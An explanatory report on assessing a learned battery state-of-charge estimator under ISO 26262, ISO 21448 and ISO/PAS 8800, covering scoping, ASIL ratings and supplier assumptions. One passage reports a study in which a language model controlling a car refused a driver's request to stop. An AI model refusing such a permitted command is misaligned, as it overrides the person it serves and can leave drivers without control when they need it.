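# Using ISO 26262's ASIL classification and independent assessment to assure learned vehicle components under ISO/PAS 8800

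## The standards, their terms and the battery estimator used as the example

ISO 26262 is the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, the discipline that deals with harm from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the first edition in 2011 and the current one in 2018. Carmakers and their suppliers use it to rate how dangerous a malfunction would be, decide how strictly they must develop the parts involved, and have people who did not build those parts check the work.

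Some vehicle functions now contain trained models, whose behaviour comes from data rather than instructions a reviewer can read line by line. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts ISO 26262 to artificial intelligence (AI) without replacing it. It also draws on ISO 21448, a 2022 standard on harm that occurs without a malfunction.

### ISO 26262: harm from malfunctions

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) adapts IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, to series-production road vehicles of every kind except mopeds. It deals with two sources of malfunction. Random hardware failures happen when a physical part, such as a sensor or a memory cell, fails. Systematic faults are mistakes people make during specification, design or production, so every copy of the product has them.

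ISO 26262 applies to an "item", which is a function of the whole vehicle and the systems that implement it. Any part of an item, from a complete system down to a piece of software, is an "element". Early in a project, the developers carry out a hazard analysis, in which they work out what could happen if the item malfunctioned and give each hazardous event an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). They then write a safety goal for each hazardous event. This is a top-level requirement that carries the event's ASIL into the design.

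ISO 26262 excludes fire, heat, toxic substances and the release of energy unless malfunctioning electronics directly cause them. It therefore covers a cell that leaks gas because the electronics kept charging it, but not one that leaks because of a flaw in its own chemistry. The standard also excludes nominal performance, which is how well a system does its job when it works as intended. That exclusion is awkward for trained models, because a model can run exactly as built and still give a poor answer.

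ISO's standards are voluntary, and a company usually adopts ISO 26262 because its customers expect it. But under Part 2, which covers safety management, a company that claims compliance must meet every requirement, with two exceptions. It may tailor its safety activities and show that a requirement does not apply, or it may give a reason why non-compliance is acceptable and have that reason evaluated under the standard's rules. A developer whose neural network does not fit a rule meant for ordinary code can use either exception.

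ISO 26262 has three kinds of checks on a project, called "confirmation measures". In a confirmation review, a reviewer judges whether a document or other product of the work gives convincing evidence that it contributes to functional safety. In a functional safety audit, an auditor examines whether the project's process meets its objectives. In a functional safety assessment, an assessor examines whether the item or element achieves the objectives of ISO 26262. How independent these people must be of the developers depends on the ASIL.

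These definitions changed between the 2011 and 2018 editions. In 2011, a confirmation review established that a work product met the requirements. The 2018 vocabulary instead requires "sufficient and convincing evidence", and ISO lists the shift towards objectives among that edition's main changes. This helps anyone judging a trained model, because a reviewer now has grounds to assess the argument as well as check compliance with each clause.

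### ISO 21448: harm when nothing has broken

Suppose a camera keeps a car in its lane and low sun washes out the road markings. The car drifts even though every component works and the software has no bug. ISO 26262 does not cover this case because it is based on the assumption that the intended function is itself safe, as ISO (2022) explains in the introduction to ISO 21448.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) fills that gap. Its central term is "functional insufficiency", which means that either the specification leaves out something that matters or the system performs too poorly under some condition to be safe. ISO acknowledges that such shortcomings could be classed as systematic faults, but treats them separately because they need different remedies. Engineers have to look for the conditions that trigger the bad behaviour, which may include some that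 nobody has thought of yet, and then change the function, restrict its use or improve its sensors. ISO adds that poor perception and weak robustness to varying sensor input are particularly relevant to functions that use machine learning.

ISO 21448 applies only where safety depends on situational awareness and the vehicle gets that awareness from complex sensors and algorithms, as in emergency braking or automated driving. A trained model that takes temperature and voltage readings as input does not clearly fall within that scope.

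### ISO/PAS 8800: both standards, adapted to AI

A publicly available specification (PAS) is a document that ISO issues when an industry needs guidance before a full International Standard is ready. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is 172 pages long and covers undesired vehicle behaviour caused by hardware errors, systematic errors or inadequate outputs in the vehicle's AI elements. It focuses on machine learning but does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks.

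ISO/PAS 8800 tailors or extends clauses of ISO 26262 for malfunctions and extends the concepts of ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies. It also covers some systems that ISO 21448 does not, and ISO gives the example of an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance. ISO places hazard analysis outside the scope of the new document and treats it as work on the whole vehicle under the existing standards, so a developer who used ISO/PAS 8800 alone would have no ASIL or safety goal to start from.

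The specification is not a full International Standard, but it has a clause headed "Requirements for conformity", so a developer can claim to conform to it and an assessor can test the claim. According to the introduction, ISO considers it impossible to give detailed process or product requirements that would reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, because AI applications vary so widely and the techniques change so fast. The specification instead gives principles for building an assurance argument, a structured case that links a safety claim to its evidence and assumptions and that each project has to write for itself. An assessor can check that the case exists, that it follows the principles and that the evidence supports it. Whether the remaining risk is low enough is a judgement about that one case, because the specification sets no general threshold.

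### Which editions apply, and until when

All three documents are in force, and ISO has marked them for revision. It reviewed the software part of ISO 26262 in 2024 and confirmed it as current.

The third edition of ISO 26262 has been delayed. *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), a notice from the testing and certification company UL, gave 2027 as the likely year of publication. For machine learning, it listed a tailored application of the software part, guidelines on handling training data, and alignment with ISO/PAS 8800. Work on the software part formally began on 21 October 2024, according to the project record for *Road vehicles* at DIN, the German standards institute. In July 2026, the consultancy Omnex gave a later timetable in its *Automotive Standards Update*: a draft for national bodies to vote on in the last quarter of 2027, a final draft in the first quarter of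 2028, and publication in the second quarter.

ISO's project page gives no publication date. It shows a second working draft whose comment period has closed, and ISO's record for Part 1 dates that step to 3 March 2026. A working draft is an early stage, and the formal votes are still ahead. Mid-2028 is therefore the best available estimate, but it is probably optimistic because Omnex's timetable leaves about three months between the voting draft and the final draft. Omnex also counted about 300 comments on the software part, more than on any other part, and listed machine learning validation among the gaps the committee still has to close.

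ISO has also begun to build on the AI specification. On 7 October 2026 it registered two projects for full International Standards under the title *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*. One will define concepts, and the other will set general requirements that later parts can refine for particular methods such as machine learning. According to DIN, work on a separate technical report on applying ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive use cases has been under way since June 2026. None of these documents is ready to use, so an assessor who starts work in December 2026 will have to rely on the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 and the 2024 AI specification for well over a year.

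### The battery estimator

State of charge is the usual measure of how full an electric car's battery is. It gives the remaining charge as a percentage of the battery's capacity. The driver sees it as remaining range. The battery management system, the electronics that monitor and control the cells, also uses it to prevent overcharging and deep discharge, so state of charge matters for safety.

No sensor measures the state of charge directly, so the car has to estimate it. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, a case study from the Swedish research institute RISE, list three ingredients of the conventional method. The simplest is charge counting, which keeps a running balance of the current that flows in and out:

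state of charge now = state of charge at the start + 100 × (charge in − charge out) ÷ capacity

Any steady error in the current sensor accumulates in this sum. If the sensor reads half an ampere too low throughout a ten-hour charge, the sum is 5 ampere-hours too low, which makes the estimate for a 100 ampere-hour battery five percentage points too low. Engineers can correct the sum using the battery's voltage at rest, which corresponds to a known state of charge, but the battery of a car in use is often not at rest. They can also add physical models of the cell's electrochemistry. All of these methods are difficult because batteries behave nonlinearly, and their behaviour changes with temperature, age and the rate of discharge.

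A learned estimator replaces these calculations with a trained model. The one that Skoglund and colleagues examined takes voltage, current and temperature as inputs, each scaled between zero and one. It is a recurrent neural network with long short-term memory cells, which carry information forward from one reading to the next. The network takes in 300 successive readings, produces one percentage, then starts afresh on the next 300. It therefore does not accumulate error over hours as charge counting does, but it also contains no explicit physical relation between voltage and charge that an engineer could check.

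The model was trained in earlier research on measurements of one type of lithium-ion cell over six mixed discharge cycles. It performs well at 25 °C. Skoglund and colleagues believe their results also illustrate what would happen in cycles that include charging. An assessor would want more than this belief, because the worst accident with this estimator happens while the car is charging.

That accident starts with a reading that is too low. If the battery is 95 per cent full but the estimator outputs 80, a charging controller that relies on the estimate alone will add another 20 points, taking the battery to 115 per cent of its capacity. Overcharging heats the cells and decomposes the electrolyte, the liquid that carries charge inside them. In extreme cases it leads to thermal runaway, in which the heat drives reactions that release still more heat. The cells give off gas, and Skoglund and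 colleagues treat the escape of that gas into the passenger compartment as the most severe hazard, one they tie closely to underestimation. If the reading is too high, the driver runs out of range and the battery may discharge too deeply. Their design includes a simpler, non-learned monitor that uses voltage and temperature to block the network's estimate when it could lead to thermal runaway.

The same false reading of 80 per cent can have different causes. A current sensor may have failed, or a programmer may have made a mistake in the code that scales the inputs, and ISO 26262 covers both. The reading can also be wrong when every part works as intended, for example because the cells are old and cold and behave unlike anything in the training data. This is a functional insufficiency, but the estimator falls outside ISO 21448 because it has no camera or radar and builds no picture of its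 surroundings. ISO's engine control unit falls outside it for the same reason. Skoglund and colleagues therefore use ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 together and regard the two as sufficient for a system without complex sensors.

Whether an outside assessor can judge this estimator using ISO 26262 depends on two questions, which may well have different answers. The first is whether the framework can organise the work: establish what could go wrong, set how strict the development must be, pass requirements down to the model and assign an independent person to check the result. There is good reason to expect it can, because overcharging is the same hazard whether charge counting or a neural network produced the low reading.

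The other part is whether the methods in the standard can provide the confidence the framework requires. With ordinary software, an engineer can read the code and trace a requirement to the lines that fulfil it. Skoglund and colleagues say that most trained models are largely opaque, so neither inspection nor formal proof can establish whether a model meets its safety requirements. They also warn that behaviour can become unpredictable in rare conditions that differ from the training data. Even if a project had filled every role and signed every document, its assessor could still lack grounds to believe that dangerously low readings are rare enough.

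## Deciding what is to be assessed and under which standard

An assessor must first establish which part of the car a safety claim covers. Developers could use "the estimator" to mean the network's weights, the software that contains the network, or the whole charging function that relies on its output. Different standards apply to these, and sound evidence about one proves little about the others.

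### The layers of an AI system

The outermost boundary is the item, which for the overcharging hazard is the function that charges the battery and keeps it within its limits, together with the sensors, electronics and switches that implement it. The neural network is not an item, because its output has no effect on the vehicle until a controller acts on it. It has no safety goal of its own, so it only has to meet the requirements developers pass down from the item.

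Skoglund and colleagues summarise the three layers that ISO/PAS 8800 distinguishes inside the item. An AI system is an element that provides AI-based functionality and contains one or more AI components. An AI component can be a step that prepares the input or processes the output, or an AI model. The AI model, such as a trained neural network with its weights, makes the inference.

The term "AI system" is easy to misread because ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 26262 use "system" differently. In the 2012 edition of ISO's guideline to ISO 26262, a system includes at least a sensor, a controller and an actuator. The battery estimator only supplies a number to a controller, so it is an AI system under ISO/PAS 8800 but one component of a system under ISO 26262. A supplier's statement that its "AI system" conforms therefore doesn't cover the charging system.

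Skoglund and colleagues place the item, all non-AI elements and any AI component that is not a model under ISO 26262. The AI system as a whole and the AI model come under ISO/PAS 8800. For the battery estimator, this gives the following allocation:

| Part of the battery example | Layer | Leading standard |
|---|---|---|
| Charging and battery protection as a whole | Item | ISO 26262 |
| Sensors, charging controller and switches | Non-AI elements | ISO 26262 |
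| Monitor that can block the estimate | Non-AI element | ISO 26262 |
| Estimator as a whole, from sensor readings to percentage | AI system | ISO/PAS 8800 |
| Code that scales the readings to between zero and one | AI component, but not a model | ISO 26262 |
| Trained network with its weights | AI model | ISO/PAS 8800 |
| Processor and software library that run the network | Execution platform | ISO 26262 |

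The last row of the table also relies on Hawkins (2025), *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, which was written for the British standards body BSI and applies the specification to a traffic-sign detector. Hawkins lists a requirement that a project must still meet ISO 26262 for random hardware faults and classic systematic faults, including those that affect the network. For example, if a memory cell fails and changes one of the weights, ISO 26262 treats this as a hardware failure, even though the weight belongs to the AI model. The table therefore shows which standard leads for each part, but ISO 26262 still applies to these faults within the model.

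A fault can also come from a mismatch between the items in two rows. Suppose a network was trained on voltages scaled between 2.8 and 4.2 volts, and a software team then adapts the code to a new car whose cells allow up to 4.35 volts. At 4.1 volts, the new code gives the network (4.1 − 2.8) ÷ (4.35 − 2.8) = 0.839. In training, that number stood for about 3.97 volts, a less full cell, so the network's estimate will probably be too low, which is the dangerous direction. Separate reviews of the code and the model would miss this fault, because the code meets its specification and the model performs well on correctly scaled data. Whoever assesses the AI system as a whole has to check that both use the same voltage limits.

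ISO/PAS 8800 also covers the effects that AI outside the vehicle can have on the vehicle's safety, but not the development of that AI. ISO allows developers to use the document as a reference for such work where nothing more specific exists. If a carmaker estimated battery ageing on a server and sent the result to the car, the car's assurance argument would have to cover wrong results from the server, but the development of the server's model would be outside the document's scope.

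These boundaries may move during a project. The developers may find that they cannot obtain data for some condition, or that the network does not generalise to it. According to Hawkins, they must then tell the developers of the surrounding system that the AI system does not fully meet its requirements, or meets them for only some of its possible inputs. For example, the battery network might prove reliable only above freezing. The carmaker could then restrict charging in the cold or use another method there, and the assessor would have to examine that arrangement instead of the one originally planned.

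### When ISO 21448 applies

The table omits ISO 21448 because the battery estimator has no complex sensors. If the network detected pedestrians in camera images, an assessor would need all three documents.

ISO/PAS 8800 covers the estimator's functional insufficiencies, so the assessor does not need ISO 21448 here. ISO 21448's methods are still worth borrowing because the estimator, like a perception system, uses incomplete signals to infer something it cannot measure, and it may fail in combinations of conditions that nobody tested. A systematic search for such combinations, for instance old cells in cold weather, would be useful even if the developers do not claim to conform to the standard.

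A low rating under ISO 26262 does not justify leaving out ISO 21448 for functions that rely on complex sensors. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at Qualcomm (2026) examined a driver-assistance function that allows hands-off driving on suitable roads. If a perception model wrongly judges a road to be suitable, the function may switch on when the driver needs to steer. The researchers rated this event as QM (quality management), the class that needs no ASIL, because the driver remains responsible for the car. Under ISO 21448, however, they found that the same event could cause severe injuries and required further assessment of the remaining risk.

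Abbaspour and colleagues then assumed that this risk was too high without measuring it. Their example therefore shows that the two standards can lead to different conclusions, but not how often this matters in practice. An assessor should decide which standards apply by looking at what the function does and how it senses the world, before looking at its ASIL.

### Whether ISO 26262 alone could be enough

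A developer might argue that a small network with three kinds of input does not need ISO/PAS 8800 at all. In the introduction to that specification, ISO accepts that ISO 26262 is sufficient for some AI technology. It equates this technology with Class I of ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety in all industries that ISO published jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces the report unchanged. It defines three technology classes:

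- **Class I:** developers can build and review the technology using existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards do not fully cover the technology, but developers can identify additional requirements and methods that reduce the risk as far as necessary.
- **Class III:** existing standards do not cover the technology, and no known methods can make up for this.

One component can contain parts from different classes. The libraries that carry out a network's calculations may be Class I, because reviewers can check them like any other software. The deep learning model that uses them is more likely to be Class II or III. For the battery estimator, then, only the trained network's class is in doubt.

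A model that learned from data can still be Class I if engineers can analyse and verify what it learned. For example, a developer might fit a curve to measurements of a battery's resting voltage and charge. An engineer can plot the curve, check that it rises throughout and compare it with what is known about the cell, so ISO 26262 should be enough for that estimator. The network that Skoglund and colleagues examined turns 900 numbers (three quantities at 300 moments) into one percentage, and an engineer cannot check its weights one by one against the physics of the cell. The technical report lists neural networks as a common example of models too complex for this kind of analysis. A network's small size helps only if it makes the analysis possible. It does not do so here, so this estimator is not Class I.

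The choice between Class II and Class III depends on the network's use as well as its design, because Class II requires methods that achieve "the necessary risk reduction". That reduction depends on the ASIL and on how much of the work a monitor takes over. Developers have many additional methods for testing such a network, so Class II is a reasonable working assumption. If those methods could not provide the confidence the ASIL requires, the same network would be Class III for that use.

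The report also grades how a product uses AI. At usage level A1, the AI is part of a safety-related system and can make automated decisions. The estimator is at this level if the charging controller acts on its output and nothing else prevents overcharging. At level C, the AI is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly. An estimator behind a fully effective monitor would be at this level, because poor estimates would make the monitor intervene more often. ISO regards ISO/PAS 8800 as relevant at both levels, so adding a monitor does not automatically take the estimator out of scope. Scope depends on whether the developers can be expected to allocate safety requirements to the AI.

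At levels A to C, the scheme allows only models that finish learning during development. This excludes an estimator that adjusts its own weights in the car, which designers have good reason to want because cells age.

An assessor does not have to record a class, because the technical report presents its scheme as an example and ISO/PAS 8800 does not explicitly use it. But the scheme helps an assessor respond to a developer who says ISO 26262 alone is enough. That developer is in effect claiming Class I, and should be able to show the analysis of the trained model that supports the claim.

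ISO and IEC are developing ISO/IEC TS 22440 as the successor to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). According to BSI, the scope will stay the same. Part 1 will set requirements, whereas the 2024 report gives only guidance. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the project record for Part 1, describes it as a document to use together with the applicable functional safety standards, so it will not replace ISO 26262. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project record for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. BSI's catalogue still lists the 2024 report as current, so for now an assessor should keep using its classes.

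### When the model comes from a supplier

So far, the developers of the estimator have known which car it is for. A supplier might instead train a model before selling it to several carmakers. ISO 26262 provides for this with the "safety element out of context", which a supplier develops from assumed requirements before knowing which vehicle will use it. Chipmakers often develop microcontrollers this way.

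The supplier begins by assuming what a future item will require of the element. For the estimator, it might assume that the reading must never be more than five percentage points too low during charging, and it would also assume an ASIL for that requirement. It then writes down assumptions of use, which are conditions the rest of the car must meet. For example, the car might have to provide a set of sensor readings every second and stop charging if no estimate arrives. The supplier develops the element to meet the assumed requirements and passes on the assumptions with the safety documentation.

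Later, a carmaker carries out its own hazard analysis and derives the real requirements for the element. Its engineers compare these with the assumed ones and check that the car fulfils every assumption of use. If the car takes readings only every two seconds, for example, they have to analyse the effect. Unless they can show that it is harmless, they must change the car's design or get the supplier to change the element.

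An assessor who visits the supplier can therefore reach only a limited conclusion. According to ISO's guideline, an assessor needs the complete item to judge whether functional safety has been achieved. The carmaker has the integrated item assessed in a final assessment, which can rely partly on the supplier's reports. A certificate for a ready-made battery model is useful only to the extent that the model's assumptions match the car.

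### Can a supplier write down the training distribution?

A typical assumption of use for a microcontroller is a range of supply voltages, which a carmaker can measure. The most important assumption behind a trained model is that the data it receives in the car will resemble its training data. To make this checkable, the supplier would have to describe which inputs occur in the training data, in what combinations and how often.

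Hawkins describes a model's inputs in two ways. The syntactic input space is the format and technical characteristics of the data. For the battery, the supplier can specify the units, the time between readings, the scaling limits and the sequence of 300 readings, and the carmaker can check all of these. The semantic input space is the range of conditions in which the vehicle must operate safely. For the battery, it includes the cell's type, temperature and age, and how people drive and charge the car. A supplier can state these conditions too, but mostly as categories and ranges, which leave a lot out.

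Suppose the training data include charging currents of up to 50 amperes, but only in bursts of a few seconds when the car brakes and recovers energy. A steady charging current of 40 amperes is within the stated range, but the network has never received a sequence of 300 such readings. Checking each reading separately would miss the problem.

A model's average error also depends on the mix of conditions in the test data. Suppose a model is wrong by an average of 1 percentage point in warm conditions and 6 points in the cold, and 5 per cent of the test data come from cold conditions. Its overall average error is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 6 = 1.25 points. In a car that spends 60 per cent of its time in the cold, the average error is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 6 = 4 points. A supplier that quotes only 1.25 points is assuming that the car will be in the cold 5 per cent of the time, and the carmaker may not notice.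 It would be better to state the error for each condition, so that the carmaker could compare the worst relevant figure with its requirement without knowing how often each condition occurs.

An assumption that is true when the car leaves the factory may also become false as the cells age. Skoglund and colleagues call for continuous monitoring in service to check that the assumptions made during training still hold. The car can do some of this monitoring itself. In Hawkins's example, the software that prepares camera images can reject those that are too dark or noisy, which can trigger a safe state in the surrounding system. Similarly, the battery's scaling code could reject voltages outside the training range, and the car could switch to charge counting. But the code could not reject readings based on a cell's age, because the network's inputs do not include age.

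A supplier can turn part of the training distribution into assumptions of use: the data format, the type of cell, the permitted ranges and the error in each condition. It can describe the rest by documenting its dataset, but the carmaker cannot use a checklist to confirm that its own conditions resemble that dataset. An assessor should ask for evidence from the carmaker's own cells and charging patterns.

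### Upstream and downstream assurance

The carmaker has least control when it uses a general-purpose model. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) studied large language models that turn a driver's spoken requests into vehicle commands. They distinguish between upstream assurance of the general-purpose model itself and downstream assurance of its use in a particular vehicle. The AI company that trains the model does not design it for any one car, and the carmaker has no control over the data or the training.

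To see what could go wrong, the researchers tested four language models in Talk2Drive, an open-source program that transcribes speech, has a language model choose an action and runs the matching command. They spoke 30 requests, ten each for motorways, intersections and parking. When asked to stop the car, GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist, while the other three models chose to stop. One of Gemini 3 Flash Preview's commands took 105 seconds from speech to action.

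The researchers also compared the models' choices with a simple keyword rule, which the models matched in 57 to 70 per cent of cases. This does not measure accuracy, because the rule itself made odd choices, such as changing lanes when the driver asked to speed up. Thirty requests are also too few to show how often dangerous failures occur, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. But the refusal to stop illustrates the split, because Feakins and colleagues treat excessive refusal as an upstream problem and a downstream test exposed it. A carmaker could find the fault with such a test but could not retrain the model to remove it.

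A ready-made battery model is easier to assess because its supplier built it for one task and can document the data and training. If a carmaker commissions the model, it can also use a development interface agreement, in which ISO 26262 requires customers and suppliers to agree who provides which evidence and how the assessment will work. The supplier would then have to show which cells and conditions the training covered and how large the errors were in each. The carmaker would check the assumptions of use, the scaling limits and the model's behaviour with its own batteries. If the carmaker buys a finished model and the supplier will not disclose the upstream evidence, it has to rely on its own tests and the monitor, and must choose another model if these are not enough for the ASIL.

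## Classifying the hazard and giving the estimator an ASIL

In the hazard analysis, a hazardous event is a malfunction combined with a situation in which it could hurt someone. Two examples are overcharging in a garage at night and overcharging while the car brakes on a motorway. The carmaker's engineers give each event three ratings, which together determine its ASIL.

### The three ratings

Severity (S) is how badly the event could injure people. Exposure (E) is how much of the time the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. Controllability (C) is how likely the driver or other people are to avoid the harm once the malfunction has happened. Brewer, Nasser and colleagues (2018), in *Safety Management of Automotive Rechargeable Energy Storage Systems*, set out the scales as follows:

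| Rating | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | At least 99 per cent of people can usually avoid the harm |
| 2 | Severe and life-threatening injuries, survival probable | Less than 1 per cent of operating time | At least 90 per cent can usually avoid it |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | 1 to 10 per cent of operating time | Fewer than 90 per cent can usually avoid it |
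| 4 | (no such rating) | More than 10 per cent of operating time | (no such rating) |

Engineers can also rate exposure by how often a situation arises. *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017) lists four classes: E1 for situations that arise less than once a year for most drivers, E2 for a few times a year, E3 for once a month or more, and E4 for almost every drive.

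A table in ISO 26262 turns the three ratings into a class. If none of them is zero, adding them gives the same class: 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B, 7 is A, and anything less is QM. If any rating is zero, the event gets no ASIL. For example, ratings of S0, E4 and C3 add up to 7, but the event injures nobody, so it needs no ASIL.

Of the 36 combinations without a zero, one gives D, three give C, six give B, eight give A, and the other 18 give QM. From ASIL A upwards, changing a single rating by one step moves the class by one level.

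Adding the class numbers works because the steps on two of the scales are roughly tenfold. The upper limit on operating time rises from 1 per cent at E2 to 10 per cent at E3, and the upper limit on the share of people who fail to avoid the harm rises by the same amount from C1 to C2. Adding these steps is therefore like multiplying probabilities. Severity has no such numerical scale, so the sum can be used to rank events but not to calculate their risk.

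### Rating a reading that is too low

Skoglund and colleagues assign no ASIL to their estimator. The closest published ratings come from the study by Brewer and colleagues, which the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) commissioned. Two teams with industry experience separately analysed a generic electric-car battery under ISO 26262, and a third used a different method of finding hazards. In the appendices, NHTSA (2018) lists one team's ratings for a battery management system that underestimates the state of charge:

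| Situation | S | E | C | Sum | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charging unattended in a garage, with fire alarms | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | B |
| Charging unattended in a garage, without fire alarms | 2 | 4 | 3 | 9 | C |
| Recovering energy while braking at high speed | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 | A |

A hazard takes the highest class among its situations, so overcharging caused by a low reading is ASIL C on these figures.

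The team chose E4 because it estimated that unattended charging takes up more than 10 per cent of operating time. That is easy to accept if charging counts as operation, because a car driven for one hour a day and charged for two spends two thirds of its operating time charging. Controllability depends on whether the house has a fire alarm, since most people inside will wake up and get out if one sounds but may not notice the fire otherwise. A carmaker cannot know whether a customer's house has an alarm, so C3 is the safer choice.

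The severity rating is the easiest to dispute. S2 means that survival is probable, but the team also expected that a battery fire could spread from the garage into the living area. An analyst who considers a family asleep upstairs could reasonably choose S3, which would raise the sum of the ratings to 10 and make the hazard ASIL D. With severity at S2, if cars charged unattended for only 5 per cent of their operating time, exposure would be E3 and the hazard would be ASIL B.

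The class for braking depends on how the analyst counts exposure. The team measured it by duration and chose E2, because this kind of braking takes up less than 1 per cent of operating time. But if the estimate is already too low when the driver sets off with a full battery, the danger arises the first time the car recovers energy, however briefly it brakes. Exposure then depends on how often drivers set off with a full battery. If they do so once a month or more, exposure is E3 and the class is B; on almost every drive, the exposure rises to E4 and the class to C.

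The rating also depends on location. For a battery that overheats while charging in the street, the same team chose S2, E3 and C1 because pedestrians can walk away, and this combination gives QM. A team that considered only public charging points could therefore conclude that overcharging needs no ASIL. An assessor should check the list of situations before checking the ratings.

Gas from the cells is harder to classify. The NHTSA team rated its release S0 because they judged that it put nobody at risk, whereas Skoglund and colleagues treat gas in the passenger compartment as the most severe hazard. The S0 rating fits an empty car in a garage, while the more severe judgement requires somebody inside. If the gas could kill the occupants (S3), people sit in a charging car for between 1 and 10 per cent of its operating time (E3), and more than 90 per cent of them would get out in time (C2),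 the hazard is ASIL B, so the hazard with the worst injuries does not necessarily have the highest ASIL. If the occupants were often asleep, controllability would be C3 and the hazard would be ASIL C.

ASIL C is therefore a reasonable working classification for overcharging, but an assessor should expect ASIL D if the carmaker's evidence on battery fires supports S3. The assessor can also compare the carmaker's ratings with the examples in an informative ISO document that applies the ISO 26262 hazard analysis to vehicle batteries.

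### Sudden loss of drive at speed

The estimator can also contribute to a hazard on the road. Suppose the battery is almost empty but the estimate is 20 per cent. The driver joins a motorway, the cell voltage collapses under load, and the protection electronics disconnect the battery. The NHTSA team rated a sudden loss of drive in fast, heavy traffic, with another vehicle close behind, as S2, E4 and C3, which gives ASIL C. The severity rating allowed for seat belts and airbags. The team also assigned ASIL C to the loss of power steering, power brakes and lights that can follow when the battery no longer supplies the car's low-voltage electronics.

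Whether a high reading leads to this event is debatable, because the same team listed overestimation of the state of charge as causing no hazard. The study's other ISO 26262 team recorded two hazards that a high reading could plausibly cause. An electric car that runs out of energy can slow down unexpectedly, and an over-discharged battery can overheat during recharging. A hybrid would not have the first problem, because its engine can still drive it.

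The ASIL depends heavily on what else the car does as the battery runs down. If the car limits power gradually and warns the driver when cell voltage drops, the loss of drive is no longer sudden, and most drivers would have time to leave the road. That could justify C2 or C1 and lower the ASIL to B or A. The analysis should still include high readings, because a developer who assumed that only low readings mattered might train the network to err on the high side.

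Preventing one of these hazards can also cause the other. Disconnecting the battery stops it from overcharging, but at speed it removes the drive. The NHTSA team rated overcharging during braking ASIL A and loss of drive ASIL C, so it is better for the car to stop recovering energy and use its ordinary brakes instead.

### From the hazard to the estimator

The safety goal for overcharging carries the hazard's ASIL C. It could be, for instance, that the electronics must not charge the battery beyond its safe limit. The engineers divide this goal into requirements for individual elements. The charging controller must stop charging at the limit, and while the car is charging, the estimate must not be below the true value by more than a stated margin. Both requirements are ASIL C. Inside the estimator, the requirement applies to both the scaling code and the trained network, because a fault in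 either could violate it. The carmaker can assign a lower class only through decomposition, which means splitting the requirement between sufficiently independent elements.

An ASIL thus belongs to a requirement. In *Developments in ISO 26262* (2024), a presentation from the engineering company HORIBA MIRA, Ward complains that people use the term "ASIL" too readily without proper context. If a supplier offers an "ASIL C network", the assessor should ask which requirement has that ASIL and which hazard the requirement came from. The supplier may have developed the network against low readings during charging and never considered high readings on the road.

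If the carmaker accepts both hazards, the estimator has one requirement that limits low readings and another that limits high ones. The two requirements may have different classes, such as ASIL C and ASIL B. With ordinary software, developers can sometimes put functions of different classes in separate modules and show that neither interferes with the other. The battery network produces both kinds of error with the same weights, so its developers cannot separate the two requirements this way and have to develop the whole network to the higher class.

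Using a neural network neither raises nor lowers the ASIL, as the NHTSA ratings illustrate. The team rated the same accident several times with different causes: a current sensor that reads too low, an estimate that is too low, and a charging controller that overcharges the battery. Each cause received the same ratings, ASIL B with a fire alarm, C without one and A during braking, because the people at risk face the same fire whichever part failed.

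In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the hazard analysis for BMW's traffic-jam system, which drives on motorways at up to 60 kilometres per hour without the driver watching the road. At that stage, they consider only what the vehicle does wrong and see no need to distinguish the causes. For example, a programming error, a flipped bit in memory and a misclassification by a trained model can all make a car brake for no reason.

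Engineers rate the hazard as if the malfunction had already happened, so the ASIL doesn't depend on how likely the network is to fail. It doesn't rise because the network's behaviour is harder to predict, or fall because the network is more accurate than charge counting. Doubts about the network are a reason to demand more evidence or add a monitor. The ASIL could change only if the network changed what the car does. For example, a carmaker that trusted the network's estimates enough to charge the cells closer to their limit would have to rate the hazard again.

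### How far experts disagree

Khastgir and colleagues tested how consistently experts rate the same events. They invited 12 practitioners from North America and Europe to a workshop. Eight were functional safety specialists who had taken part in the ISO 26262 committee's discussions, and the other four were engineers who applied the standard in development. Nine of the 12 worked for suppliers.

The participants worked in three groups of four and rated two hazardous events for a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 kilometres per hour. In one event the pod drives into a pedestrian or cyclist, and in the other it brakes unintentionally. There were four rounds of 25 minutes. The researchers shuffled the groups after the first and third rounds. Before the third, they handed out rules that tied severity and controllability to quantities such as speed, distance and time to collision. The groups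 reached these classes:

| Round | Rules | Pod hits a person | Pod brakes unintentionally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A, B and C | QM, A and B |
| 2 | No | QM, C and C | QM, A and A |
| 3 | Yes | Three different classes, up to two levels apart | Three different classes, up to two levels apart |
| 4 | Yes | Up to two levels apart | A, A and A |

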